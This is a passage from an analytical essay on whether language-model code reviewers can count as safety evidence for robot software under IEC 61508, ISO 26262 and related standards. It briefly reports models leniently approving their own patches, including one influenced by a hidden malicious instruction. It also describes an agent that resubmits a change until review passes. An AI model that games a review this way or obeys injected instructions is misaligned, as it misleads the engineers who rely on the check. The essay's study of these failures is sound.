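Some of those rejections were justified. The test code for one of the original benchmarks never ran its own checks, so any function that loaded counted as correct. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels. One search found 39 of these programs, and for 29 of them, a model that rejected the program had identified the defect. Twenty-two of the 39 failed only at a numeric limit, much as `drive` does when its clock runs out. A benchmark that counts such reports as false alarms penalises a model for finding defects that a robot builder needs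 to know about.

With corrected labels, the models wrongly rejected 3.7 per cent of correct programs when asked for a verdict alone and 5.9 per cent when asked to explain and fix. They accepted 1.0 and 0.8 per cent of faulty programs, respectively. In a batch of 100 programs, ten of them faulty, asking for an explanation and a fix would therefore add about two false alarms and produce about nine fixes that pass the tests. That seems worthwhile if an engineer reads the review, although a third of the rejections under this prompt would be of correct code.

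False alarms do more harm if a coding agent applies every suggested fix automatically. Of 121 fixes for programs that still counted as correct after the corrections, 35 failed the tests or didn't run. In *CIVER*, Song, Haque and colleagues (2027) propose a way to screen objections first. A valid objection should no longer apply once someone repairs the fault it describes, but should still apply after an unrelated edit. Their trained checker told faulty code from its repaired version in 77 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

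Jin and Chen proposed running the original program and the model's fix on the same tests, and dropping the model's objection if both behave alike or only the fix fails. In the replication, this removed 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs but raised misses from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. A valid objection can be dropped if the tests don't reach the fault.

A reviewer that can run code may also test the wrong thing. Farrag had Codex, with GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 programs. It caught all 157 faulty programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It issued commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of these it ran only its own corrected version of the program. Such a run can show that the fix works, but not that the original was faulty.

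### From textbook programs to real changes

Jin and Chen used short, self-contained textbook functions, as did Farrag. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models on 100 small changes with planted bugs and on 50 real bug-fix pull requests (proposed changes to a project). The best model's F1 score fell from 0.847 on the planted bugs to 0.066 on the real changes.

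Part of that fall comes from the scoring. The researchers treated the changed sections of each real fix as the locations of bugs, but the fixes also contained reformatting and tidying, so a model could lose points for not flagging harmless lines. On a separate set of 50 real pull requests, where people had listed the problems, the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5) scored 0.364. Of its findings, 56 matched the list and 116 didn't. Some of the 116 may have been real problems that nobody had listed, but an engineer would still have had to check them all.

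Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, studied 2,269 real reviews that went through several rounds. Models did worse as the rounds went on, partly because they confused problems the programmer had already fixed with new ones.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the most careful recent test on real code. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's own tests, but stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could run the code and write new tests. Opus, the strongest, approved 67 per cent of the wrong patches at low effort and 45 per cent at high effort, the lowest rate for any model at any setting.

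Across all three models and settings, the models approved the patch in 290 of 495 reviews of wrong patches and rejected it in 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones. The table applies these rates to 100 changes, ten of them faulty, and does the same with the rates from the textbook programs with explanations and fixes.

| Expected result per 100 changes | Textbook programs | Django patches |
|---|---:|---:|
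| Faulty changes reported | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Faulty changes approved | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| False alarms | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Share of approved changes that are faulty | 0.1% | 6.6% |

For the Django patches, the model's approval lowers the chance that a change is faulty only from 10 to 6.6 per cent. The 6.6 per cent may be somewhat too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the written request may not have required what the stricter tests checked. But the Django column is closer to a robot team's situation, because code usually reaches review after passing its tests, so the remaining faults are those the tests didn't catch. A starting rate of 10 per cent is also not too high for code written by agents. By Shen and colleagues' count, the stricter tests rejected 18.6 per cent of the agents' patches that had passed the ordinary ones.

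### The same code, another verdict

A language model can give different answers to the same question. In the replication, 3,341 requests happened to be answered twice, and the verdict changed for 88 of them, or 2.6 per cent. Rejections of correct code were much less stable, with 28 of 167, about one in six, becoming acceptances on a second try.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) shows a similar difference in security scans of JavaScript. Models scanned the same code five times. Of 158 findings that matched a known vulnerability, 134 appeared in every run. Of 161 other findings, only 22 appeared in every run and 80 appeared just once. The known vulnerabilities were the ones Snyk's own commercial scanner had reported, so the other findings weren't necessarily wrong. Even so, an engineer would have received a different list to check after each run.

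Overall scores can be even less stable. In *VeeReview* (2026), a small open model scored 19 pull requests three times each and gave only five of them the same overall score every time.

Whether repeated runs help depends on why the model misses faults. Suppose one run finds 60 per cent of them. If every fault has a 60 per cent chance of being found in each run, three runs will find almost 94 per cent. If the model always finds the same 60 per cent, extra runs will find nothing new. Real models are probably somewhere in between. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), five runs of one model had only 27 detected problems in common, and merging several reviews into one improved the scores.

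Repeating a review is dangerous when the first approval ends the process. If a model rejects a certain faulty change nine times in ten, a programmer who submits it up to five times without altering it has a 41 per cent chance of getting it approved. A coding agent told to keep trying until the review passes might do this without anyone noticing. In a system like RADAR, which can merge changes without a human reading them, a rejection should therefore stand until someone changes the code or shows that the objection was wrong.

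### When only the names change

The names and comments that help a model find logic errors can also mislead it. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that renaming alone can change a model's conclusion about code, even when the code's behavior stays the same.

Other rewrites have similar effects. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), rewriting programs in ways that left a known vulnerability in place reduced the agents' average success rate from 32.8 to 19.1 per cent. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scored models' explanations of vulnerabilities instead, and edits that didn't affect the vulnerability lowered that score by 26.7 per cent. Prompts that named the kind of weakness to look for reduced the loss to 14.5 per cent.

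Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models that write checks for chip designs. After the researchers gave the signals neutral names, one model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but 10.2 per cent of its previously correct answers became wrong. The other model's accuracy rose by almost ten points, even though 19.5 per cent of its previously correct answers became wrong. The new names had apparently removed some misleading clues and some useful ones.

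In `drive`, suppose the programmer had named the function `scanner_distance_m()`, although it returns millimetres. The comparison with 1.5 would then look correct, and a model that relied on the name would approve it. A team can easily check for this by replacing the names with neutral ones and running the review again. If the verdict changes, a person should find out which name it depended on and whether that name is accurate.

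### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A team might hope to make up for one reviewer's misses by adding another. Take 100 faulty changes and two reviewers who each miss ten of them:

| Overlap | Second reviewer's misses among the 10 the first missed | Second reviewer's misses among the 90 the first found | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misses are independent | 1 | 9 | 1% |
| Half the misses are shared | 5 | 5 | 5% |
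| All the misses are shared | 10 | 0 | 10% |

The second reviewer misses ten changes in every row, so the team can't tell from each reviewer's miss rate which row applies. To find out, it has to give both reviewers the same known faults and count how many both miss.

Engineers met this problem long ago in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the machine compares the results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) explains that the method assumes the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that shared failures make the method less effective than in the ideal case, but still useful. Reviewers that share some errors can still be useful together too, for example if they miss 5 per cent of defects instead of 10.

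*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how often two reviews found the same errors, using 30 documents and pieces of code with 150 planted errors. Of the errors that either review found, both found 52.2 per cent when the same model wrote both reviews, and 37 to 46 per cent when different models did. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 42.7 per cent. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also weak because only a third of the material was code, and Song had to discard one set of runs because it wasn't clear that a model had produced the text.

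Models from different companies can share errors because they learn from much of the same text. Song cites a study that tested more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models overlapped more. If the same holds for code review, better models will miss fewer faults, but a second model will catch a smaller share of the faults the first one missed.

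Kumar and colleagues conclude that models largely find the same bugs, and in 19 of their 150 samples none of the five models found anything. But their figures for pairs of models can't be right. They report that pooling two models' findings lowered the share of problems found from 29.3 per cent to at most 22.6 per cent, but adding a second list of findings can't remove anything from the first.

A second reviewer also adds its own false alarms. If two reviewers each independently reject 6 per cent of correct changes, together they reject almost 12 per cent. A team could act only on faults that both report, but then a fault would get through if either reviewer missed it.

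### A model that reviews its own code

When the same model writes and reviews a change, the same misunderstanding can easily affect both steps. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, concedes that a model may fail to notice the kinds of flaws it tends to write. For missed defects in general, it proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly built on different models, to approve each change.

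Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of two models on 116 programming-contest problems in Python. The reviewer, which could not run any code, read the draft and returned either the same program or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts | Repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
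| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 5 |

When Opus reviewed its own programs, it broke as many as it repaired. GPT-5.5 repaired no more of Opus's wrong drafts than Opus did, and it broke 13 correct ones, but it repaired nearly two thirds of its own mistakes. In this test, the reviewer's skill and the quality of the draft mattered at least as much as whether a different model did the review.

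Models also appear to judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models judged an action to be safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just produced. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch influenced by a malicious instruction hidden in the model's input.

Reviewing the code in a new session, without the conversation in which the model wrote it, is an easy remedy but may not help much. In Song's experiment, a new session raised the F1 score only from 27.1 to 28.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. The new session leaves out the earlier conversation, but the model's training is the same. If that training led to errors about what an interrupt can do, the same errors will affect the review.

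### Believing an analyser's assurances

A model can also pick up mistakes from its tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix, together with notes from a static analyser, some of them deliberately false. A false assurance might state that line 12 checks for a negative index when it only returns an error code. A false alarm stated that a check was missing from a function that had one.

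The model deepseek-chat detected 75 per cent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64 per cent when given false assurances about the same operations. When the experiment was repeated with seven other models, four of them lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not make any model significantly less accurate, and deepseek-chat improved, clearing 79 per cent of the repaired functions instead of 67 per cent.

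The models' answers suggest why. When told in a note that a check was missing, the models looked for it and usually found it, but when told that it was there, they tended to repeat the claim without looking. Deepseek-chat could recognise most of the false assurances but often didn't check them. It disputed only 28 per cent of them, compared with 80 per cent of the false alarms. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76 per cent of the individual claims in the false assurances and 79 per cent of those in the false alarms.

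This matters for teams that combine a model with an analyser. In the earlier example, the analyser correctly reported that `store` was safe for a 64-bit `int`, but the robot's `int` had 32 bits. A model might notice the problem if it read the code without that report, but it may not check if it sees the report first, and then both would miss the problem.

Telling the model to be sceptical does not reliably help. The instruction that worked best at first presented each assurance as a claim to verify, but it gave no significant gain on new functions. A better method was to have the model check every claim in a separate request, then show it which ones the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. A second model gained half as much, which was not statistically significant.

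The experiment used single functions, and a careful reader could refute its false notes from the code alone. Real assurances may depend on code elsewhere and be harder to check. True notes improved accuracy by only about two points, so a team loses little by having the model review the code before it sees any clean report, and keeping both lists of findings. It's better not to let the model revise its own list afterwards, because models that reviewed first and then reconsidered with the notes were only slightly better protected against false ones.

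### People who read after the model

People are prone to the same error, which psychologists call automation bias. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, many developers feared that relying on AI had made their own reviews insufficient. A survey of 202 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that developers who review code carefully don't check everything an agent does. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent still often approved some kinds of agent action, such as running a command, without a close look.

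*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes in open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last, and their comments on particular lines became 22 per cent less frequent. Their approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so they hadn't become more lenient in general. The AI agents may have improved, which would make the higher approval rate reasonable, but the study had no measure of code quality that could settle this.

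That study concerns code written by AI, and there seems to be no direct evidence on how well people review code that an AI reviewer has already approved. A robot maker would need that evidence before counting the person and the model as two separate safeguards. A team could collect some by planting faults that the model is known to miss, showing the model's approval to half of the reviewers, and comparing how many faults each half finds.

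Suppose the model misses ten of 100 faults. A person who hasn't seen its verdict misses one of those ten, while a person who has seen that the model approved the code reads faster and misses four. Four times as many faults reach the robot, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. The simplest precaution is to hide the model's verdict until the person has written down their own.

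## What safety standards require of a tool that reviews code

A team can decide on its own to hide a model's verdict until a person has reviewed the code. But a manufacturer that wants the model's review to count as evidence of a robot's safety must convince an assessor, who works from published standards. The standards in force contain very little about language models, though they have long had rules for software tools.

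These standards cover functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control systems working correctly. The basic one is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It gives each safety function, such as slowing a robot near a person, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function in constant use, SIL 2 permits fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and SIL 3 fewer than one in ten million.

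Engineers can estimate how often a relay will wear out but not how often a programmer will make a mistake, so assessors judge software mainly by how people developed and checked it, including the tools they used. In *IEC 61508*, a talk from the certification company UL Solutions, EL-Sayed (2024) lists software tools among the causes of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in development rather than wear.

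### Tool classes in IEC 61508

The 2010 second edition of IEC 61508 sorts development tools by how their errors could affect the finished program. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, quotes the definitions. The table's last column adds examples with a language model.

| Class | Possible effect of the tool | Examples in the standard | A language model in this role |
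|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | none of its output can reach the executable program | text editor, requirements tool | tidies the wording of a requirements document |
| T2 | can fail to reveal a fault but can't create one | static analyser, test coverage tool | reads `drive` and lists suspected faults |
| T3 | its output contributes to the executable program | optimising compiler | rewrites `drive` |

A model that overlooks the clock fault leaves it in the program but doesn't introduce it, so the model belongs in class T2. The class depends on the tool's job, not on its benchmark score or whether it contains a neural network.

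The same model moves to T3 once its own code can reach the robot. The reviewers in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues would be T3, because they returned corrected programs instead of comments. Comments alone should not move a model to T3. They affect the program indirectly, when somebody acts on them, but so do the warnings of static analysers, which the standard puts in T2. A team that wants to keep its model in T2 should switch off suggested fixes, or at least stop anyone from merging them with one click.

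Required reviews have separate rules. According to the 61508 Association's guide, the safety plan should identify the reviewers of each document, and those reviewers must be competent. The higher the SIL, the more independent they must be of the developers, up to a separate organisation at SIL 4. These rules assume that reviewers are people. A model can help a reviewer, but a manufacturer that named the model as the reviewer would have trouble showing compliance.

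### What an assessor asks about a T2 tool

EL-Sayed criticises the second edition for neither scaling its tool requirements to the SIL nor requiring a risk analysis of tools. Only T3 tools need evidence that they conform to their specification. Assessors may ask for more, since the 61508 Association tells them to look for documentation of every T2 or T3 tool's behaviour, an assessment of how far the project relies on the tool and how it could fail, and measures against those failures.

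A model reviewer could fail in many ways. It may miss faults in long functions, be misled by a variable name, repeat an analyser's mistaken finding that code is safe, or approve code on the fifth try after rejecting the same code four times. The guide suggests four kinds of countermeasure: working around known bugs, restricting the tool to some of its functions, checking its output, and using a different tool for the same purpose. The last three suit a model well enough. Working around known bugs is harder, because programmers can usually learn to avoid what triggers a compiler bug, but nobody can list in advance the lines a model will overlook.

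The rules on versions are harder to meet. If a tool produces part of the project's official records, such as a review report, the team must record the tool's version and settings and always be able to reconstruct those records. For a model, the settings include the prompt and the software that selects the code it receives. A team that rents a model over the internet depends on the vendor to keep the old version available. A team can instead store an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, but the model may still give a different answer on a second run.

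Each new version of a tool also has to qualify. A team may reuse earlier evidence if the new version is unlikely to contain new faults, but the guide warns that nobody can assume this for complex tools such as compilers. That assumption would be even harder to justify for a language model, because a new model may be better on average and still miss a wrong unit that the old one caught.

The guide also reproduces the standard's scale of rigour. R1 covers methods with few or no objective criteria for success, such as tests based on judgement. R2 requires objective criteria that can give high confidence, and R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The recommended, but not mandatory, level is R2 at SIL 3 where such a method is available, and the highest available rigour at SIL 4. A model's opinion that `drive` looks correct would be R1. A Frama-C proof could be R3 even if a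 model drafted the annotations, provided people had checked what the annotations specify.

The guide recommends switching compiler optimisation off or keeping it at the lowest feasible level, and it treats any change of level as a significant modification. If a team followed this advice, the compiler would be less likely to remove the clock test from `drive` without the team noticing, though the overflow would still be undefined behaviour.

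### Confidence levels for cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, takes more account of what happens after a tool fails. Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* explains the two questions it starts from. Tool impact (TI) is the possibility that a malfunction introduces an error into a safety-related item or fails to detect one. Tool error detection (TD) is the confidence that other measures will prevent or catch the malfunction. As Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* describes, a table then combines the two into a tool confidence level (TCL):

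| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: the tool's errors can't affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: they can | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A model reviewer is normally TI2, because it can miss a dangerous fault, so its TCL depends on what other checks are in place. If an engineer reviews every change before seeing the model's verdict, and a sound analyser checks for overflow, the team can argue that the clock fault merits TD1. If the model replaces both and only an afternoon of testing follows, a fault that appears on day 25 will probably go undetected, so the result is TD3 and TCL3.

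The answer can differ from fault to fault. A sound analyser won't help catch a mistake about the scanner's unit, and neither will an engineer who has the same wrong belief. A team that relies on the model for both kinds of fault should classify the model by the kind that its other checks are less likely to catch. The team also needs evidence on how often those checks miss the same faults as the model. The standard sets no percentage for "high" confidence, so the team and its assessor have to agree on what is enough.

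This scheme makes it easy to use a model as an extra reader but hard to use one as a replacement. That seems right to me for a robot, although the qualification burden is heaviest where a team hoped to save the most work.

EL-Sayed lists four ways to qualify a tool under ISO 26262: a record of successful use, an evaluation of how its maker developed it, validation by testing, and development according to a safety standard. For tools at TCL3 in the two most demanding classes of automotive function, the standard favours the last two. No leading language model is known to have been

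 developed under a safety standard, which leaves validation, and that means measuring how often the model misses faults of the kinds it is supposed to find.

A record of use would build up quickly, because so many people use the same few models, but a reviewer's failures are hard to see. In EL-Sayed's example for software in a product, showing a SIL 1 failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes three million hours without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would accumulate those hours in about four months. But a missed fault can stay in the code for years before anyone connects it with the review, whereas a control program's failure may stop or crash the robot. For product software that relies on past use, the 61508 Association asks for a database of faults and a justified estimate of how many went unreported. A model's vendor would need a similar database and estimate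 for missed faults, and would have to start again with every new model or justify not doing so.

Manufacturers of conventional tools already sell qualification evidence. Ansys' *Tool Qualification Kit* describes certificates for use as a T2 tool under IEC 61508 and at TCL3 under ISO 26262, along with tests that the customer runs after installation. "TCL3" on such a certificate means that the tool has enough evidence behind it for uses where other checks are unlikely to catch its errors, though it is easy to misread as a mark of quality.

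### When a clean report replaces other work

Aviation has the clearest rule about when a developer can take credit for a tool's result, meaning count it as evidence in place of some other required activity. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, sets out what this involves at each of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how the developer uses the tool and on the software's level, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D (a failure would be minor).

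| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It automates a check, and its result also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It automates a check and justifies dropping nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If a developer of level A software uses a model to check code against a coding standard, and no person repeats the check, the model must be qualified to TQL-5. If the developer also uses the model's clean report to justify skipping tests with extreme input values, the model must meet the stricter TQL-4. Its error rate is the same in both cases, but the skipped tests could have caught errors it missed.

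At TQL-5, the user mainly has to define what the tool should do in its intended use and show that it does so. TQL-4 also requires evidence about the tool's own requirements and development. A team that rents a model from an AI company could do the TQL-5 work by itself but would need a good deal of help from the company for TQL-4.

DO-178C doesn't apply to factory robots, and the second edition of IEC 61508 has no equivalent step within T2, so an analyser is T2 whether the team keeps its other tests or drops them. Still, an assessor who asks how far a project relies on a tool is asking much the same question. A robot maker could also borrow the aviation rule for its own planning, and would then have to justify separately each activity it wants to drop because of the model's review.

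### How the robot standards lead back to IEC 61508

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. The standard relies on two machinery standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, for the reliability of safety functions. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e, where d corresponds roughly to SIL 2 and e to SIL 3.

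Both standards give simpler rules for common cases, such as an integrator who programs a certified safety controller in a restricted language. C and C++ are less restricted, and the 61508 Association's guide advises that the full rigour of IEC 61508 applies to an application written in a language such as C. ISO 13849 also refers developers to the software part of IEC 61508 for embedded software at its highest performance level. The March 2026 edition of IEC 62061 (IEC, 2026) describes several use cases for software, so a manufacturer has to establish which one applies. It also sets requirements for the independence of software verification.

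These rules don't cover all of a robot's code. If a separate safety controller enforces the speed limit and the stops, the ordinary motion program may contain no safety functions. In `drive`, however, the same loop moves the robot, limits its speed near people and responds to the stop button. The 61508 Association's guide treats all of such a program as safety-related unless the design prevents failures in the other parts from affecting the safety functions. If the safety functions have different SILs, the highest one applies to the whole program.

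The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, software that performs a safety function can count as a safety component, and an outside body must assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve. A language model that reviews code in the manufacturer's office is not a component of the robot, so this requirement doesn't apply to it. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions loaded after the machine is sold, but it has no scheme for classifying development tools.

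*Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an introduction by the consultancy Gofore, notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive. Compliance alone therefore does not give a manufacturer a legal presumption that its machine is safe. The standard's influence comes through the machinery standards and through assessors who use it for complex software.

### Tools in the third edition

IEC 61508 is being revised. Voting on part 3, which covers software, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), as did voting on parts 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The parts were still listed as in development after the vote, and both Gofore and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* give 2027 as the expected publication year. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

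The new part 3 has an annex on confidence in development tools, which is mandatory for anyone who claims to comply. EL-Sayed described a draft of its scheme in 2024, and the final version may differ. Tools that look for errors in a safety function, and can fail to find them, get impact class 2. The draft combines this with the tool's impact on functional safety, graded from 1 to 4, apparently in line with the SIL, and with the chance that the user detects the tool's errors. The result is a level called TUS, which determines how much evidence the user needs. For impact class 2, the levels are:

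| Impact on functional safety | Errors detected on the tool's own input or output | Errors detected on data derived from them | Neither |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A model reviewer takes source code as its input, so an engineer who reads the same code could catch what the model missed in the way the first of these columns describes. A test of the compiled program would belong in the second column. The 2025 draft of part 4, which contains IEC's definitions, also separates direct verification of a tool's output from indirect verification, which depends on another tool. An engineer who checks a model's finding by hand would be verifying it directly, and one who confirms it with a sanitizer would be verifying it indirectly.

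The demands would be light for many robots. If the speed limit near people has grade 2, a model reviewer would need only level 1, even if nothing else was likely to catch the errors it missed. At that level, the draft highly recommends a plan for using the tool, a classification of it and user documentation. It merely recommends most other items, such as an assessment of the tool in its actual setting.

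At level 2, the draft highly recommends that assessment, along with managing the tool's configuration, tracking its problems and documenting its history of use. At level 3 alone, it highly recommends evidence of how the tool was specified and verified during development. A model reviewer would reach level 3 only at grade 4 with no other means of detection, a rare combination in robotics.

I don't think the new edition will make it easy for a manufacturer to rely on a model. The scheme was developed around conventional tools, whose behaviour a manual can describe fairly completely. User documentation for a static analyser can list the checks it performs and its known limits. A language model's documentation can't list the faults it will find in `drive`, so a complete set of documents would give an assessor much less assurance.

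### Where a model reviewer falls in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The international standards bodies have a separate document on AI in functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024. It is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. It classifies AI along two lines, starting with how someone uses it:

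| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | in the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | a camera model stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | in the safety-related system, without automated decisions | a model diagnoses a failing sensor |
| B1 | only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | a tool helps develop code that decides when to slow down |
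| B2 | only in development, for a function that can't | a tool helps develop code that only records speeds for an engineer |
| C | outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | a route planner changes how often the arm has to stop for people |
| D | outside it and kept apart, with no effect on it | a model predicts repair costs on a separate computer |

The report also sorts AI into three technology classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review using existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards aren't enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. Class III covers AI for which even additional methods can't establish the required properties. According to the report, no adequate set of properties and methods was known for class III at levels A1 to C at the time of publication. Level D is the only exception, because AI at that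 level can't affect the safety function.

A model that reviews `drive` looks like B1. It fits level B because the report's example of that level is an offline support tool, and B1 because `drive` decides by itself when to slow down or stop. One could argue for B2 because the model only comments and a person decides, but the report's wording appears to refer to decisions made by the finished function. Someone who uses the model only as an extra reader could also argue for level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk and whose failure isn't critical.

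Level D is harder to defend. The model's comments are meant to change the code, and its approval may affect how carefully people read it. The model could therefore affect safety even if every existing check stays in place, though a manufacturer might argue otherwise.

The main question is whether a language model belongs in class II or class III. The choice between B1, B2 and C matters less, because the report treats class III the same way in all three.

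The case for class III starts with the problems the report lists for verifying AI. There may be no specification to test against, tests cover only a small part of possible inputs, and behaviour can be unpredictable or drift over time. Language models have most of these problems. Nobody can write down the correct review of every possible program, and renaming variables can reverse a model's verdict. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III than class I.

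The case for class II is that a code reviewer has advantages over a camera model on a moving robot. The camera model may have a fraction of a second to decide whether someone is in the way, while the reviewer can take an hour. The team can freeze the reviewer's version, repeat the review, replace the names with neutral ones, and pass every finding to a sanitizer or an analyser. It can also plant faults and count how many the reviewer misses. Class II allows additional methods like these. The report's statement about class III also dates from 2024, and both the models and the methods for testing them have improved since.

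Under the report, the required properties are chosen case by case, so the same model could fall into different classes for different claims. If a manufacturer claims only that the model finds some faults that people overlook, additional methods can support that claim today, which points to class II. If the manufacturer claims that any code the model doesn't flag is free of overflow, class III fits better, because the evidence so far offers no way to establish this for a language model alone.

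The report also allows different parts of a system to have different classes. With EVIDENT, an assessor could treat the analyser Eva as an ordinary T2 tool. The model-written harness would still be the weak point, so the case for the tool would have to include the automatic checks on the harness or a person who reads it.

### Whether the new AI classes cover tools

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these ideas as "software technology classes". The draft scope of part 1, published by BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard directly to class I. For class II, it also requires ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. Class III appears only in a note about the hardware that runs such software.

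The drafts don't make clear whether the classes apply to development tools or only to software in the product. The draft of part 3 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) covers software "used to develop a safety-related system" as well as software that forms part of one, and its clause on technology classes makes no exception for tools. Read literally, the draft would require a class II reviewer to satisfy TS 22440 too.

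However, the draft of part 4 lists the definitions for tools separately from those for technology classes. The headings of the new annex on tools don't mention AI, and the foreword to part 3 limits AI requirements to references to outside guidance. The more natural reading is that the annex covers every development tool, whatever technology it uses, and that any special requirements for AI tools will come from TS 22440. A manufacturer would still be wise to agree on this reading with its assessor before basing a safety case on it.

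TS 22440 is likely to matter more for model reviewers than its predecessor, TR 5469, which covers AI that helps "design and develop" safety functions. The new specification will cover AI that helps "design, develop and verify" them, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the notice for part 1 from the German standards body DIN. Reviewing code is a form of verification, so the addition of "verify" clearly brings a model reviewer within the scope.

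Work on the specification has been slow. ISO/IEC deleted an earlier project for a single document in May 2024, and the specification now has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. A joint group of experts on AI and functional safety is writing it. Comments on a committee draft of part 3, the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and no part appears to have been published. The third edition of IEC 61508 may therefore come out before the document it needs for class II.

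No certification body appears to have announced qualifying a language model as a code reviewer or to have published criteria for doing so. A manufacturer can still use one, because IEC 61508 leaves it to the manufacturer to justify its choice of tools, and a certificate is only one way to support that choice. But a robot maker that wants to count a model's clean report as safety evidence would have to build most of the argument itself, for its own code and for one fixed version of the model. It has far less to justify if it uses the model only to find additional faults and keeps its qualified analyser and human reviewers.

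## What evidence would justify accepting a model's review

A robot maker that wants an assessor to accept a model's clean report has to argue for it. The standard form for such an argument in safety engineering is an assurance case, which states a claim, lists the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the developer writes and checks the case, and a certification authority then looks for serious gaps in the reasoning or the evidence.

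The developer should look for those gaps too. In assurance cases, a rebuttal contradicts the claim directly. For example, an engineer might find an out-of-bounds write in a module that the model had passed. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim without contradicting the evidence, as when the test faults turn out to have been in the model's training data.

### A claim narrow enough to test

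A developer's claim about a model's review should specify the model, the setup, the type of fault, the code it covers and the maximum miss rate. For example, the developer might claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that a particular model in a particular setup misses fewer than 1 per cent of out-of-bounds writes in C modules under 500 lines. Nobody can test the claim that a model "reviews C code reliably", because it doesn't specify which faults the model finds or how often.

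"This setup" has to include the files the model receives with each module. For instance, a model could easily miss the fault in `store` without the file that declares the type of `value[0]`.

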